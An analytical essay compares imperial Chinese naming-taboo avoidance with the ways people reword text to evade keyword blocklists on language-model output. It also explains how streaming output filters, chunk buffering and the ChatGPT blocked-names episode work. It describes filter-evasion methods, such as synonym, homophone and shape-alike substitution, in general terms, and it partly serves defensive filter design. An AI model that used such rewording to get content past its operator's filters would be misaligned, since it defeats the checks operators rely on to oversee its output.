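# Chinese naming-taboo avoidance and the evasion of keyword filters on language model outputs

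## What is being compared, and what would count as a prediction?

In imperial China, a naming taboo (*bihui*, 避諱) forbade people, by custom and later by law, to write or say the given name of an emperor, an ancestor or another respected person. Chinese given names consist of ordinary characters, so the taboo took words out of daily use. Writers usually replaced the forbidden character with another character or word (substitution), left out one of its strokes (stroke omission), or left its place empty or filled it with a neutral mark (blanking).

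Some companies that offer language models use software to check the models' output against a list of banned words. People evade these filters by changing the wording, and some of the changes closely resemble what a Tang dynasty clerk did with his emperor's name. Could someone who knew the three Chinese methods but nothing about computers have predicted how people would evade such a filter? If so, the long record of the taboo may also help people design defences; otherwise, the resemblance is only a curiosity.

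### The naming taboo

The historian Chen Yuan (1880–1971) did the first systematic research on the custom. *清代晚期的滿文避諱制度及其演變* (張, 2026), a study of the taboo on the Manchu names of the late Qing emperors, quotes his definition: before the Republic, people could not directly write the name of the reigning ruler or of a person he honoured, and had to find another way. Chen dated the custom's beginnings to the Zhou dynasty, its fixed form to the Qin (221–207 BC) and its height to the Tang (618–907) and Song (960–1279), and said it lasted nearly two thousand years.

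*A good son is sad if he hears the name* (Adamek 2012) describes the naming taboo as a relation of rank between two people, so anybody's name could be taboo for somebody. A man avoided the names of his father, teacher and superiors, and his own children and pupils avoided his. These private taboos applied within a household, an office or a circle of friends, and the *Records of Ritual*, a Confucian classic, required a visitor to ask which names to avoid before entering a house. The emperor's name was taboo for all his subjects, and sometimes for foreigners too. When Li Weixian went as Song envoy to the neighbouring Liao state in 1043, he took another name for the occasion because the character *xian* (賢) had been the name of a dead Liao emperor.

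The taboo on an emperor's name usually lasted seven generations. His family's ancestral temple had seven places for tablets, and after a new death, a remote ancestor's tablet moved to the shrine of distant ancestors and people could use his name again. The founder's tablet never moved, so his name stayed forbidden until the dynasty fell and the next one imposed its own list of forbidden names.

The legal penalty was normally a beating. Adamek (2015), in *Good Son is Sad If He Hears the Name of His Father*, reports that under the Tang Code of 653, anyone who wrote the name of an imperial ancestor in a petition to the throne received eighty blows with the heavy stick. A slip in speech or in another official document brought fifty blows with the light stick, and using the emperor's own name brought three years of penal servitude. Death was possible but rare. Adamek also recounts the case of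 Wang Xihou, a scholar who compiled a dictionary in 1775 and, as an illustration, put the complete names of Confucius and three emperors in its introduction. The Qianlong emperor, whose name was one of them, condemned this oversight as an unprecedented crime and as rebellion, and Wang died for it. Punishments this severe belong mostly to the eighteenth century, although Sun Hao, a third-century ruler of the state of Wu, also put to death people who had broken his taboo by accident.

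### Models, tokens and filters

A language model is a program that continues text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It reads and writes in tokens, which come from a fixed set. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a few bytes (the small numbers a computer uses to store characters). The model adds one token at a time, and the user often sees the beginning of an answer before the model has written the end.

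A blocklist is a list of words or phrases that a system must not show. An output filter is separate from the model and checks the model's text before or while it appears to the user. The simplest output filters only search for blocklist entries. Others use a classifier, a trained model that judges what a text means or does.

A model can also avoid a subject without a separate filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's status, describes restrictions on Chinese models both in their training and in filters at the interface through which customers' programs reach them. It cites research showing that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoided political subjects across languages, and that this avoidance carried over to other models trained on its output. A filter at the interface could not have produced these results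 by itself.

Imperial China also had both arrangements. A well-bred official avoided the emperor's name by habit, much as a trained model avoids a subject. An examiner checked finished papers, as an output filter checks a model's finished text. Under the Song, any candidate whose paper violated a name taboo failed, according to 黃 in *略論遼金的避諱*, an article on the taboo under the Liao and Jin dynasties.

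Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, put the idea of a filter into one line. Let P be the set of all texts that the provider of the model permits. The filter is then a function f, with

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x is the model's text and x′ is some permitted text that takes its place, such as a statement that the model cannot answer. Everything now depends on how the provider draws the boundary of P. It can use a syntactic constraint, which concerns the signs in the text (no slur from a given set may occur), or a semantic one, which concerns the content (no instructions for illegal acts).

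### Rules about form and rules about meaning

A rule about form bans a particular sign, while a rule about meaning bans conveying particular content, whatever signs are used.

The naming taboo was a rule about form. The founder of the Han dynasty was named Bang (邦), which also means "state", so the dynasty's official history uses *guo* (國), "country", in many places where *bang* would have stood. The substitution was not meant to hide anything, and the commentator Xun Yue (148–209) gave the forbidden name and its replacement side by side at the start of his notes. Readers understood the history as well as before.

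Even the law defined the taboo by written form. The Tang Code exempted words that sounded like the name but were written differently, as well as either half of a two-character name standing alone, and the Ming and Qing codes kept both exemptions. Custom was stricter. 馮 explains in *李賀父諱問題之禮法及流俗考*, a study of the taboo that stopped the career of the poet Li He (790–816), that Tang writers could leave sound-alikes in documents that nobody had to speak aloud, but generally shunned them in place names, official titles and the names of examinations, which people could hardly avoid saying. Li He could not sit the *jinshi* examination because his father's name was Jinsu. In 871 an official named Li Xi lost part of his salary over a sound-alike in a petition, and was acquitted only later. The homophone taboo (*xianming*), which extended avoidance to characters that sound like the name, greatly enlarged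 the forbidden set, but it was still based on form, with sound now counting as well as shape.

The distinction is less clear in some cases. Song examiners once eliminated or demoted more than ten candidates because their personal names hinted at imperial ambitions. *清代對「胡虜夷狄」的文字避忌* recounts that in 1733 the Yongzheng emperor, a Manchu, objected to books that used blanks or substitutes for the old words for "barbarian", because avoiding the words suggested that they referred to the Manchus. In both cases, the authorities responded to what a name or an omission implied. In Wang Xihou's case, by contrast, the Qianlong emperor inferred rebellion merely from the presence of the characters, though Wang had only mentioned the names in a reference book.

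A blocklist is also a rule about form, but the people who run one seldom care about form for its own sake. Mostly, the listed words stand in for content that the operator wants to keep from readers. A list of slurs comes closest to an exception, because the words themselves do much of the harm. Blocklists are attractive because a program can determine with certainty whether a text contains a given string, while judging content is harder and less sure. But as Glukhov and colleagues point out, a text can meet every syntactic criterion and still carry the content that the provider wanted to forbid.

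A substitute that satisfies a naming taboo can defeat the purpose of a keyword filter. In parts of southern China, people avoid the word *li* (梨), "pear", because it sounds like part of an unlucky word for separation. They say "round fruit" instead, which fully satisfies the custom. If an operator puts "pear" on a blocklist because it does not want its model to discuss pears, a text about the "round fruit" passes the filter and still tells the reader about pears.

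In the notation above, P is the set of texts the operator wants to permit. Let L be the set of texts that contain no listed word. A workaround, a change of wording that gets a meaning past a blocklist, produces a text that is in L but not in P. A text that is in P but not in L, such as a laboratory manual that mentions a pear-shaped flask, is a false positive. Under the legal codes on the naming taboo, L and P were the same set. A workaround in this sense could not exist, because anyone who wrote a substitute had done what the law required.

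The same reversal happened with real users and real filters. *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering* (2011) records that people in China got around keyword censorship by replacing one character in a word with another of similar shape. The general Zhao Kui (1186–1266) had made that kind of change out of respect for his father, whose name was Fang (方). He changed the town name Fangcheng (方城) to Wancheng (万城).

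### Three tests

The Chinese record predicts something about filters only if we can derive claims from it that could turn out false, preferably including some that nobody would have made without it. A similarity noticed after the fact does not count as a prediction. Three tests seem fair: one of coverage, one of proportion and order, and one of transfer.

The simplest prediction is coverage, meaning that the workarounds people actually use fall under substitution, stroke omission or blanking. It may well fail, since Chinese writers themselves used other methods to avoid names. Among the rarer ones, Adamek lists splitting a character in two, reversing the order of two characters, describing the character in words and covering it with yellow paper. Modern inventories are broader still. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of users of the Chinese platform Weibo, lists fourteen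 techniques, including shuffled characters, text converted to images, and satire, which respondents put among the three most effective.

"Substitution" needs a fixed definition, or it could cover all of these cases, since any altered text has something in the place of something else. Here it means that another character or word stands where the forbidden one would have stood, and the rest of the sentence is unchanged. Satire that avoids the word entirely therefore counts as a miss, and so does a picture of a page. Even a high score would prove little, because one can replace, damage or remove a single sign but do little else to it in its place, and someone who had never heard of the taboo could have listed the same methods.

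Predicting proportion and order correctly would be more impressive, because it would mean that one can tell from the history which class people use when. According to 黃, writers at first mostly substituted characters and sometimes left blanks. Early in the Tang they invented stroke omission, along with the partial rewriting of characters, and this became the most common method. Adamek agrees about the date (the first known instance is probably an inscription of 677) but calls replacement the most common method. They may be describing different periods, but conflicting rankings are still a poor basis for forecasting proportions, which requires figures.

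竇 (2022), in *幸存者偏差與唐代避諱觀察*, a study of survivorship bias in the Tang evidence, cautions that the many surviving traces easily give an impression of precise rules and orderly enforcement. The bias may well favour some methods over others. A missing stroke on a stone is visible at once, whereas a well-chosen synonym is hard to detect without an older copy of the text. Records of filtering have a similar gap, since a log of blocked texts omits the workarounds that succeeded.

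The history may support a conditional prediction. Stroke omission changes how a character looks but not how it sounds, and Adamek links the method to changes in how people read. The homophone taboo declined, perhaps because silent reading was replacing reading aloud. If avoidance methods do depend on how text is read, people evading a filter should change the feature the filter compares and keep the feature the reader needs. Observed workarounds could contradict this prediction.

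The transfer test is whether three practices from the history of the taboo also work as defences in filtering. Over the centuries, rulers widened the taboo to characters that resembled the name in sound or shape. Scholars learned to recover the original word behind a substitute, and Adamek describes how they now use this knowledge to reconstruct old names and date editions. Some emperors ignored the characters on the page and judged what they thought the writer meant. The counterparts in filtering are, respectively, a longer blocklist, a step that restores the original word before the check, and a classifier. A counterpart passes the test if it raises recall, the share of forbidden content that the filter catches, without producing more false alarms than the operator can handle.

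Song officials wanted writers to use substitutes for a tabooed name, so the ban on homophones was never a defence against evasion. The scholars who restored old names had other copies of the texts to compare, all the time they needed, and often a commentator like Xun Yue who had written down the answer. The technique and some knowledge of its drawbacks could carry over to filters, but how well it worked in China is little evidence of how well it would work against a person trying to get past it.

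## How did Chinese writers avoid a tabooed character?

The usual count of three methods goes back to Chen Yuan, whose handbook *Shihui juli* ("Examples of Taboos in History") names them as the common ones. Among later scholars, Adamek describes 25 procedures under five headings, and Bian Renhai's linguistic study *漢語避諱的語言學機制* (2018) lists 18. Many of the additions are rare. According to Bian, replacement by a near-synonym accounts for the great majority of cases, followed by stroke omission, though he gives no totals.

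Bian also points out that a writer faced conflicting demands, because he had to keep the name from the reader yet write something close enough to it in shape, sound or meaning for the reader to understand which word he meant.

### Substitution

Writers usually replaced a tabooed character with one of similar meaning. The oldest known example comes from the Qin dynasty, whose First Emperor was named Zheng. His inscription on Mount Langye uses *duan* (端), "proper", where one would expect *zheng* (正), which means the same. Bamboo strips dug up in Hubei in 1975 show the same substitution, and Dou Huaiyong (竇) takes them as proof that officials avoided the First Emperor's name during his lifetime.

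Under the Han, each forbidden name had its own regular substitute. Bian tabulates 26 names from the imperial house, beginning with the founder Liu Bang's *bang* (邦), which writers replaced with *guo* (國). Mount Heng (恒山) became Mount Chang (常山), since *heng* and *chang* both mean "constant". Empress Lü's name was Zhi (雉), "pheasant", so people called the bird *yeji* (野雞), "wild chicken", and they still do. A reader who knew the list could recover the original character, but needed some context to do so, because *guo* was also an ordinary word and nothing on the page marked which instances stood for *bang*.

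Tang writers often had several substitutes for one name. The dynasty's founder was Li Yuan, whose given name (淵) means "whirling water". Writers replaced it with "water", "river" or "spring", depending on the passage. The legendary sword Longyuan, "dragon pool", thus appears as Longquan, "dragon spring", in the *Book of the Jin*, a history from 644. A township named after the sword had already been renamed Longquan in 620. According to Dou, the place lost that name in 1121, when a Song emperor banned the word "dragon" from place names, but regained it ten years later and is still called Longquan. Of the roughly 800 places that one reference work lists as renamed because of taboos, more than 95 per cent kept the new name, by Bian's estimate, and readers eventually stopped noticing that such names were substitutes.

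Some substitutes were more loosely connected to the original. When the general Hou Jing seized the throne of the Liang dynasty in the sixth century, he ordered his subjects to replace *zhou* (周), his grandfather's name, with *ji* (姬). The two words have different meanings, but Ji was the family name of the kings of the ancient Zhou dynasty. The name of the Song founder, Kuangyin (匡胤), ends in a character that sounds like *yin* (殷), another name for the Shang dynasty. The homophone taboo made that word suspect too, and an edition of the *Thousand Character Classic*, a children's primer, has *shang* (商) in its place. To recover the emperor's name, a reader had to know that Shang was also called Yin and then notice that *yin* sounded like the last character of his name.

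Other writers substituted characters that sounded the same. Late Ming printers avoided the two characters of the name Changluo (常洛) by using others with the same pronunciation (嘗 and 雒). The imperial library catalogue printed in 1793 changes the *hong* (弘) of the Ming reign name Hongzhi to another *hong* (宏) in book titles, because the Qianlong emperor's name was Hongli. Adamek remarks that six works look unfamiliar as a result. Where homophones were also tabooed, writers used a character with a similar sound, such as *guang* (光) or *kang* (康) for the *kuang* (匡) in the Song founder's name.

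The Han historian Sima Qian avoided his father's name, Tan (談). In his history, a man called Zhao Tan becomes Zhao Tong (趙同). An early commentator, Su Lin, explained that *tong*, "same", meant "the same name as my father". Pan Wuyun (2001), in *避忌讳与古音韵考证*, an article on taboos as evidence for old pronunciation, objects that readers would have struggled to work this out. A synonym was enough for Emperor Wu's name, Che (徹), because everybody in the empire knew that a different *tong* (通) could stand for it. Few readers knew the Sima family's taboos, so the substitute itself had to remind them of the missing word. Pan therefore argues that Sima Qian chose *tong* (同) for its sound. In his reconstruction, the father's name was pronounced *dom* and the substitute *doŋ*, close enough to guess but different enough to avoid an offence.

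Pan's assumption that an exact sound-alike would have broken the taboo is doubtful. Adamek finds no accepted case of a homophone taboo before the third century AD, and Bian reports that people under the Eastern Han replaced the name Liang (良) with another *liang* (梁). But Pan's distinction between public and private substitutes does not depend on that assumption, and it is relevant to filters. Someone who rewords a text to get past a blocklist is usually in Sima Qian's position, because readers have no official list of substitutes and must be able to guess what each one stands for or learn it from one another.

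When a man's given name was forbidden, a historian could use his courtesy name, a second name that educated men received on reaching adulthood. The *Book of the Jin* calls the ruler Shi Hu by his courtesy name, Shi Jilong, because Hu ("tiger") was the name of the Tang founder's grandfather. It also refers to Liu Yuan as Liu Yuanhai. Only a reader who knows the man's biography can identify him from the courtesy name, since no dictionary connects Jilong with Hu.

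A substitute could also make it obvious that a character was being avoided. Students of the official Feng Dao (882–954) had to read aloud the opening of the *Daodejing*, a Daoist classic whose first sentence contains their teacher's name, *dao* (道). Each time they reached the character, they said "not dare to say" instead.

### Stroke omission

The earliest known case of stroke omission is the inscription of 677 on the stone for the general Li Ji. It mentions another general, Wang Shichong, and the *shi* (世) in his name lacks its middle stroke because the late Emperor Taizong had been called Li Shimin. According to Bian, the reigning emperor Gaozong, Taizong's son, composed and wrote the text himself. Li Ji was born Xu Shiji, received the imperial surname Li as an honour, and later dropped the *shi* because of the taboo. Earlier cases of stroke omission may exist, but Adamek considers them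 impossible to confirm, since characters were written in so many ways before the Tang that a missing stroke need not indicate a taboo.

Writers still substituted other characters. Takata (2021), in *Sound Changes to Avoid Using Taboo Characters*, cites a Buddhist scripture that two translators put into Chinese in 679, two years after the stone. They avoided the same *shi* by changing a title of the Buddha from "World-Honoured One" to "Holy Honoured One".

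Stroke omission soon had official backing. Dou quotes an eighth-century handbook of Tang government that required copyists of classics, histories and other books to leave tabooed characters incomplete. The court later had twelve Confucian texts carved in stone as a standard for examination candidates, a project finished in 837. The carvers did much the same, omitting strokes from some characters and changing the form of others. Omitting strokes kept the wording of the classics intact and was easy to reverse, and Song printers restored the strokes after the Tang fell.

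In practice, writers varied in how they followed the rule. On stone, the incomplete *yuan* (淵) of the Tang founder's name usually has one standard form, but Dou finds nine avoidance forms of it in the manuscripts from Dunhuang, an oasis town in the far west where a sealed cave preserved tens of thousands of manuscripts. One copyist used different forms in two of his manuscripts. Officials' epitaphs also vary. One from 742 omits strokes from both *hu* (虎) and *shi* (世). Another, for a county magistrate buried three years later, has a complete *shi* but omits a stroke from *dan* (但), "but", which contains the name of a later emperor.

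Qing writers also applied the method to characters that contained a forbidden one. The Kangxi emperor (r. 1661–1722) was named Xuanye, so writers left the last stroke off *xuan* (玄), "dark", both on its own and inside other characters. Adamek lists nine such characters, including the words for "bowstring" (弦), "dazzle" (炫) and "ship's side" (舷).

Bian attributes the success of leaving out a stroke to its ease and to people's habit of mentally completing a damaged shape. The reader recognizes the word and sees at once that it is taboo. Adamek suggests that the missing stroke may also have reminded people not to say the word aloud. Some readers still needed help. In his glossary of Buddhist texts, compiled in the 930s, the monk Kehong gives the pronunciation and correct form of an incomplete "tiger" (虎), then explains that a stroke is missing because of a former emperor's name.

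### Blanking

Leaving a name out may be the oldest method. Adamek traces it to a Zhou custom of not calling people by their names. In the simplest form, the writer skipped the character and left no gap. An inscription at the Dengci temple refers to the general Wang Shichong as Wang Chong (王充), which looks like a complete name, so a reader who had never heard of him would not suspect that anything was missing.

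More often the writer left an empty space. This showed that a character was missing, but it could be ambiguous, because scribes also left a space before words for the emperor or the dynasty as a sign of respect. A mark in the gap was clearer. One edition of the *Book of the Southern Qi* has an empty frame (囗) in the name of the general Xiao Shunzhi, with a note above it that reads "Song taboo". The same history calls the founder of the Southern Qi *moujia* (某甲), roughly "so-and-so", using *mou* (某), "a certain". From the third century to the Tang, writers also put the word *hui* (諱), "taboo", where the name belonged. The *Records of the Three Kingdoms* does this for Cao Pi, the first emperor of the Wei.

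None of these marks contains any part of the name. *Mou* and *hui* can stand for any forbidden name, so the reader has to identify the person from his title, his deeds or the rest of the sentence. This is easy with an emperor but may be impossible with an obscure official.

### Beyond the three methods

Confucius's given name, Qiu (丘), shows how the methods overlap. Song copyists replaced it with *mou*, and Pan mentions works that omit one of its horizontal strokes. In 1724 the Yongzheng emperor ordered people to write 邱 instead, which is also pronounced *qiu* and adds a component to the original character. This can count as a substitution by sound or an alteration of the original.

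Adamek puts alterations under a separate heading. In his preface to the Orchid Pavilion poems, the calligrapher Wang Xizhi (307–365) avoided his great-grandfather's name, *lan* (覽), by adding a component to make a different *lan* (攬). The family of the Yuan scholar Jin Lüxiang had changed its surname from Liu (劉) to Jin (金) by removing most of the character. In 148 BC, an official avoided an empress's name by replacing one component, which changed Yu (渝) to Yu (喻). All three results are existing characters that replace the originals, so they count as substitution under the definition in the previous section, with the substitute chosen by shape.

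Writers could also take characters apart or join them together. During the tenth century, people with the surname Jing (敬) had to give it up because of an emperor's name, and some split it into Gou (苟) and Wen (文). The historian Li Yanshou fused the two characters of Zhang Dayuan's (張大淵) given name into a single rare one (奫), which still contains the whole forbidden *yuan*. Others described the character in words, calling *yan* (炎, "flame") "two fires" because it consists of the character for fire written twice.

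Several other methods kept the forbidden character on the page, which none of the three standard methods did. Under the Song minister Cai Jing, people reversed *caigeng*, the name of a thick soup, to *gengcai* because it sounded too much like his name. Chen Jing, an editor of the Kangxi dictionary, inserted a character into his name and became Chen Tingjing. Song scholars working on old texts sometimes left an emperor's name unchanged and covered it with a slip of yellow paper, probably because yellow was the imperial colour.

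An author could also leave a gap and ask someone else to fill it. Shao Jingbang (d. 1558) wrote an account of the Pavilion of One Mirror, although *jian* (鑒), "mirror", was his father's name. He left out every *jian*, and a small note records that a certain Li Tong filled in the taboo characters. This completed the text without Shao having to write his father's name himself.

### Did people change the pronunciation?

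Omitting a stroke from a character did not help someone reading aloud. One remedy was to keep the character but pronounce it differently, though scholars disagree about how common this was. The traditional example is the word for the first month of the year. Its first character (正) normally has a falling tone, as in the First Emperor's name, but in this word people pronounce it with a level tone. A Tang commentator concluded that the Qin had changed the tone to avoid saying his name.

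Chen Yuan did not believe this. In the passage that Pan quotes, he maintains that most of the supposed changes before the Tang had other causes, and that most of the later ones existed only in theory. Pan agrees about the first month. Dialects all over China have the level tone in this word, and so does Vietnamese, which probably borrowed it in antiquity. The short-lived Qin could hardly have changed everybody's speech so thoroughly, and it is hard to see why it would have changed this word but not the many others written with the same character. The level tone also seems to be older than the Qin. In the *Classic of Poetry*, the character rhymes with level-tone words where it means "chief", and the first month is the chief month.

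Takata uses Tang evidence to defend the view that people also avoided a tabooed character by changing its pronunciation. The emperor Gaozong's name was Zhi (治), "to govern", which writers often replaced with the synonym *li* (理). A Dunhuang copy of the *Thousand Character Classic* with pronunciations in Tibetan letters gives *li* for 治. This alone could be one reader's momentary politeness. But in several Dunhuang copies of a Zen Buddhist text, the copyists wrote the word *li* (離), "to leave", with whatever character had the right sound, and one of them used 治. He can only have done so if he was used to reading 治 as *li*. The same spelling appears in other manuscripts from long after 806, when the taboo on the name is thought to have ended. A popular dictionary from Dunhuang likewise gives the pronunciation of "tiger" as *wu*, the sound of a common substitute (武), without any reservation.

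So at least two characters acquired a lasting second reading, although the manuscripts come from a single remote town. Takata presents this as a refutation of Chen, who, according to Takata, denied that the practice existed at all. The passage in Pan is more cautious, since it twice says "most". The story about the First Emperor is probably false, but some Tang readers did change the sound, so the two positions are compatible. For later periods, Adamek considers the examples too numerous to dismiss. His best-known example comes from the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, in which the heroine Lin Daiyu reads her mother's name, Min, as *mi* whenever she meets it in a book, and leaves out a stroke or two when she writes it.

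### When could people use the name?

The *Records of Ritual* limited the duty of avoidance by time, person and place. A son began to avoid his father's name only after the ceremony that ended the wailing, about a hundred days after the death. He had to avoid his grandparents' names only while his parents were alive, and he did not have to avoid the names of relatives whom he mourned for only five or nine months. An official did not observe his own family's taboos in front of his ruler, and the names that the ruler's wife avoided were taboo only in the women's quarters. If a name had two characters, either could be used without the other. Confucius, whose mother was called Zhengzai, would say *zheng* or *zai* but never both together.

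People could use tabooed names freely when reading the classics of poetry and history, writing compositions, or sacrificing in the ancestral temple. Adamek explains the last exemption by the belief that the dead came only if called by their real names. A later chapter, in James Legge's translation, *The Lî Kî*, extends the exemption to teaching: "In school there was no avoiding of any character in the text." Whether a character was forbidden therefore depended on who used it, where and for what purpose, which a reader cannot tell from the character alone.

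People respected these limits unevenly. The last emperor of the Wei (r. 260–265) avoided his father's name everywhere except at sacrifices, as the book prescribed. But the Qin had already extended the taboo to living rulers, which made the rule about mourning largely pointless. People also ignored the exemption for the classics, as the missing strokes on the Tang stones show. In the fourth century, the taboo on the empress dowager Achun's name spread beyond the palace and even affected a classic. For a time the *Spring and Autumn Annals* had to be called *Yangqiu*, because its usual title, *Chunqiu*, contained her *chun*.

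Subjects sometimes avoided more characters than their rulers required. Emperor Taizong of the Tang issued an edict reminding people that they could use either character of his name, Shimin, separately, but they went on avoiding both. The scholar Duan Yucai (1735–1815) blamed a misreading of the rule that people do not avoid two-character names "partially", which many took to mean that they must avoid them completely. Deference was probably another reason. The Jin emperor Aizong (r. 1224–1234) asked why an official had dropped one character from his name, which the emperor did not want. A minister replied that the man had done it out of reverence. According to Zhang Lingxiao (張), the court returned to the old rule in the late Qing, from the Xianfeng reign (1850–1861) onwards.

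### From the page back to the name

A substitute leaves the reader with a different word, often with no sign that anything has changed. An incomplete character shows that it has been altered but can still be read. A blank shows that a character is missing but not which one, and if the writer has closed up the gap, the reader can't see the omission either. Modern editors also have to handle these cases differently. *避諱字(Handling of taboo glyphs)*, a technical note on preparing an old dictionary for computer encoding, deals with an edition that has both replaced characters and missing strokes. The editors consult another edition when a character has been replaced, but can start from the printed character when a stroke is missing.

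| Method | What changes on the page | How the reader recovers the name |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution by meaning | A synonym or related word appears, usually unmarked | From a known list of substitutes, a commentary or another copy |
| Substitution by sound | A character with the same or a similar pronunciation appears | By saying it aloud and checking what fits the sentence |
| Courtesy name | A person appears under his second name | By knowing his biography |
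| Stroke omission | The character lacks a stroke | By sight |
| Added, removed or exchanged component | A character of similar shape appears | From the shared component and the context |
| Empty space or frame | A gap or an empty box appears | From the context, a note or another copy |
| *Mou* or *hui* | A general word, "a certain" or "taboo", fills the place | By working out which person the passage concerns |
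| Split character or description in words | The parts appear separately, or a phrase describes them | By putting the parts together |
| Reversed order | The same characters appear the other way round | By turning them back |
| Yellow paper | A slip covers the intact character | By looking under the slip |
| Gap filled by another person | Nothing, apart from the handwriting and perhaps a note | By reading normally |
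| Changed pronunciation | Nothing | By sight; a listener has to know the altered reading |

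## How do keyword filters on model outputs work, and who uses them?

An output filter usually has to check an answer while the model is still writing it, whereas a Song dynasty examiner had the finished paper. The filter must therefore decide how to handle incomplete sentences and sometimes incomplete names.

### From the model to the screen

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recorded how five Chinese chat services send answers to a user's browser in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. The service may first check the user's question with an input filter. It may then search the web and pass the results to the model. As the model writes, the server sends the text in small chunks over a connection that stays open until the answer is complete. For example, one answer from Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi began with the chunks "The", " Op" and "ium",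 the start of "The Opium Wars".

The output filter joins each new chunk to the text before it and searches the result for blocklist entries. If it finds one, the service can stop the answer and display an error message, replace the answer with a prepared sentence, or withdraw text the reader has already begun to read. In Glukhov and colleagues' formula, x′ is the error message or prepared sentence. Withdrawal doesn't quite fit the formula because the reader sees part of x before x′ replaces it.

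Where a filter is placed determines whom it affects. A filter built into a chat app does not affect developers who use the same model through a programming interface (API), or people who download the model and run it themselves.

From the outside, a filter can look like a model trained to refuse. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek blocked a question, the page showed what looked like an ordinary refusal, and a "content-filter" error appeared only in the network traffic. The models also refused some questions themselves, but less reliably. On average, they refused such a question in three out of five attempts. Training could also change an answer without producing a refusal. Asked five times in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed, Alibaba's chatbot Qwen replied once that he had not been dismissed and that this was a normal rotation of officials. The other four times,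 it cited the official announcement and reports of an affair. Ablove and colleagues conclude that companies under strict legal controls add filters because training alone is too unreliable.

### Ways of matching

The simplest filter looks for an exact match, meaning the same characters in the same order. If the blocklist contains "pear", the filter finds "pear" but not "Pear", because capital and small letters have different code points (the numbers Unicode assigns to characters). It also falsely flags "appear", "spear" and "pearl", which contain "pear". In English, the operator can avoid most of these false alarms by requiring a space or punctuation mark on both sides of the word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so an entry for *baitian* (白天), "daytime", also matches the first two characters of *bai tian'e* (白天鹅), "white swan", unless another program first divides the sentence into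 words.

A case-insensitive filter converts both the text and the blocklist to lowercase before comparing them. This is a simple form of normalisation, the rewriting of text into a standard form. Lowercasing has no effect on Chinese characters, which have no capitals.

Pattern matching uses regular expressions, formulas that each describe a set of strings. The expression "pears?" matches "pear" and "pears", since the question mark makes the letter before it optional. Another expression might match a person's name with or without a middle initial. A single expression can replace dozens of entries, but its author has to think of the variants in advance, and a loosely written one also matches harmless text.

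A combination rule blocks a text only if it contains every word in a listed set, in any order. An operator could allow "pear" and "auction" separately but block any answer with both. Ablove and colleagues cite research from 2016 that found such rules on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Confucius followed a similar rule with his mother's two-character name, using either character alone but not both together. Combination rules cause fewer false alarms than separate entries for the same words, but they are harder to apply to text that arrives in pieces.

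### A name in three pieces

Suppose a blocklist contains the name "David Mayer" and the model writes "The name is David Mayer". The first three words arrive together, and the name follows in three pieces: "David", " May" and "er". A filter that checks each piece alone finds nothing, because no piece contains the whole name. A filter that joins the pieces can detect the name, but by then the reader may already have seen "David May".

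To keep the name off the screen, the filter has to delay the text slightly. "David Mayer" has 11 characters, including the space. After each search, the filter holds back the last 10 characters and releases the rest:

| Piece that arrives | Text the filter searches | What the reader has received |
|---|---|---|
| "The name is " | "The name is " | "Th" |
| "David" | "e name is David" | "The nam" |
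| " May" | "e is David May" | "The name is" |
| "er" | " David Mayer" (match) | "The name is", then an error message |

The filter only needs to hold back ten characters, because an eleventh would complete the name and the search would find it. If it held back nine and the final "r" arrived alone, it would already have released the "D".

An entry of *n* characters requires a delay of *n* − 1 characters, and the longest entry on the list sets the delay for the whole filter. A three-character Chinese name needs a delay of only two characters. If the filter also has to check that "David Mayer" is not the beginning of "David Mayerson", it must wait for one more character. The filter can save time by holding text back only when the latest characters match the start of an entry.

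A delay of ten characters is hardly noticeable. Combinations of words are more difficult, because the second word may come several paragraphs after the first, and some regular expressions can match text of any length. The operator must then either hold back the whole answer, which makes the service feel slow, or display it and risk having to withdraw it.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT noticed that it could not produce the name David Mayer. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the chat ended at once if the name appeared anywhere in the user's prompt. The same happened with Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, two American law professors. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) also lists Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT broke off with a message such as "I'm unable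 to produce a response", but the names caused no problems in OpenAI's API or on its test site for developers.

Ars Technica attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter, which checks the model's output against a list of names written into the program. The effect of including a name in the prompt is consistent with this, since an answer usually repeats the name the user asked about. Sewell (2024), in *Solved*, claims more specifically that ChatGPT used regular expressions to find the names. It may have, but exact matching would have looked the same to users. Sewell also says the people on the list tried to sue OpenAI, but Turley told 404 Media that he had not filed a lawsuit.

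The list probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he had been imprisoned for bribery, when he had in fact exposed misconduct at a company. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley and a Washington Post article reporting it. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about how people can use European privacy law to have their data deleted from ChatGPT.

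It is disputed whether complaints explain the whole list. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objects that Ars Technica was only speculating about the reasons. The Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in a comment that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it. That is weak support, because OpenAI had not answered his questions about the names either. Zittrain had not asked for a block, and nobody knew of a complaint by Faber, a television presenter. ChatGPT did not block the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation. Complaints therefore account for some of the names but do not predict which ones ChatGPT blocked.

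OpenAI gave a specific explanation only for David Mayer. It told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and it had lifted the block by early December. According to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, which reprints a New York Times report, the company said the tool had flagged the name to protect privacy. A spokesman added that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people for the same reason.

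A filter that matches a name cannot tell which person with that name the text is about. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Name matching had already caused problems for a real David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias, and the professor faced disrupted travel, frozen payments and blocked letters until his death in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the ChatGPT block.

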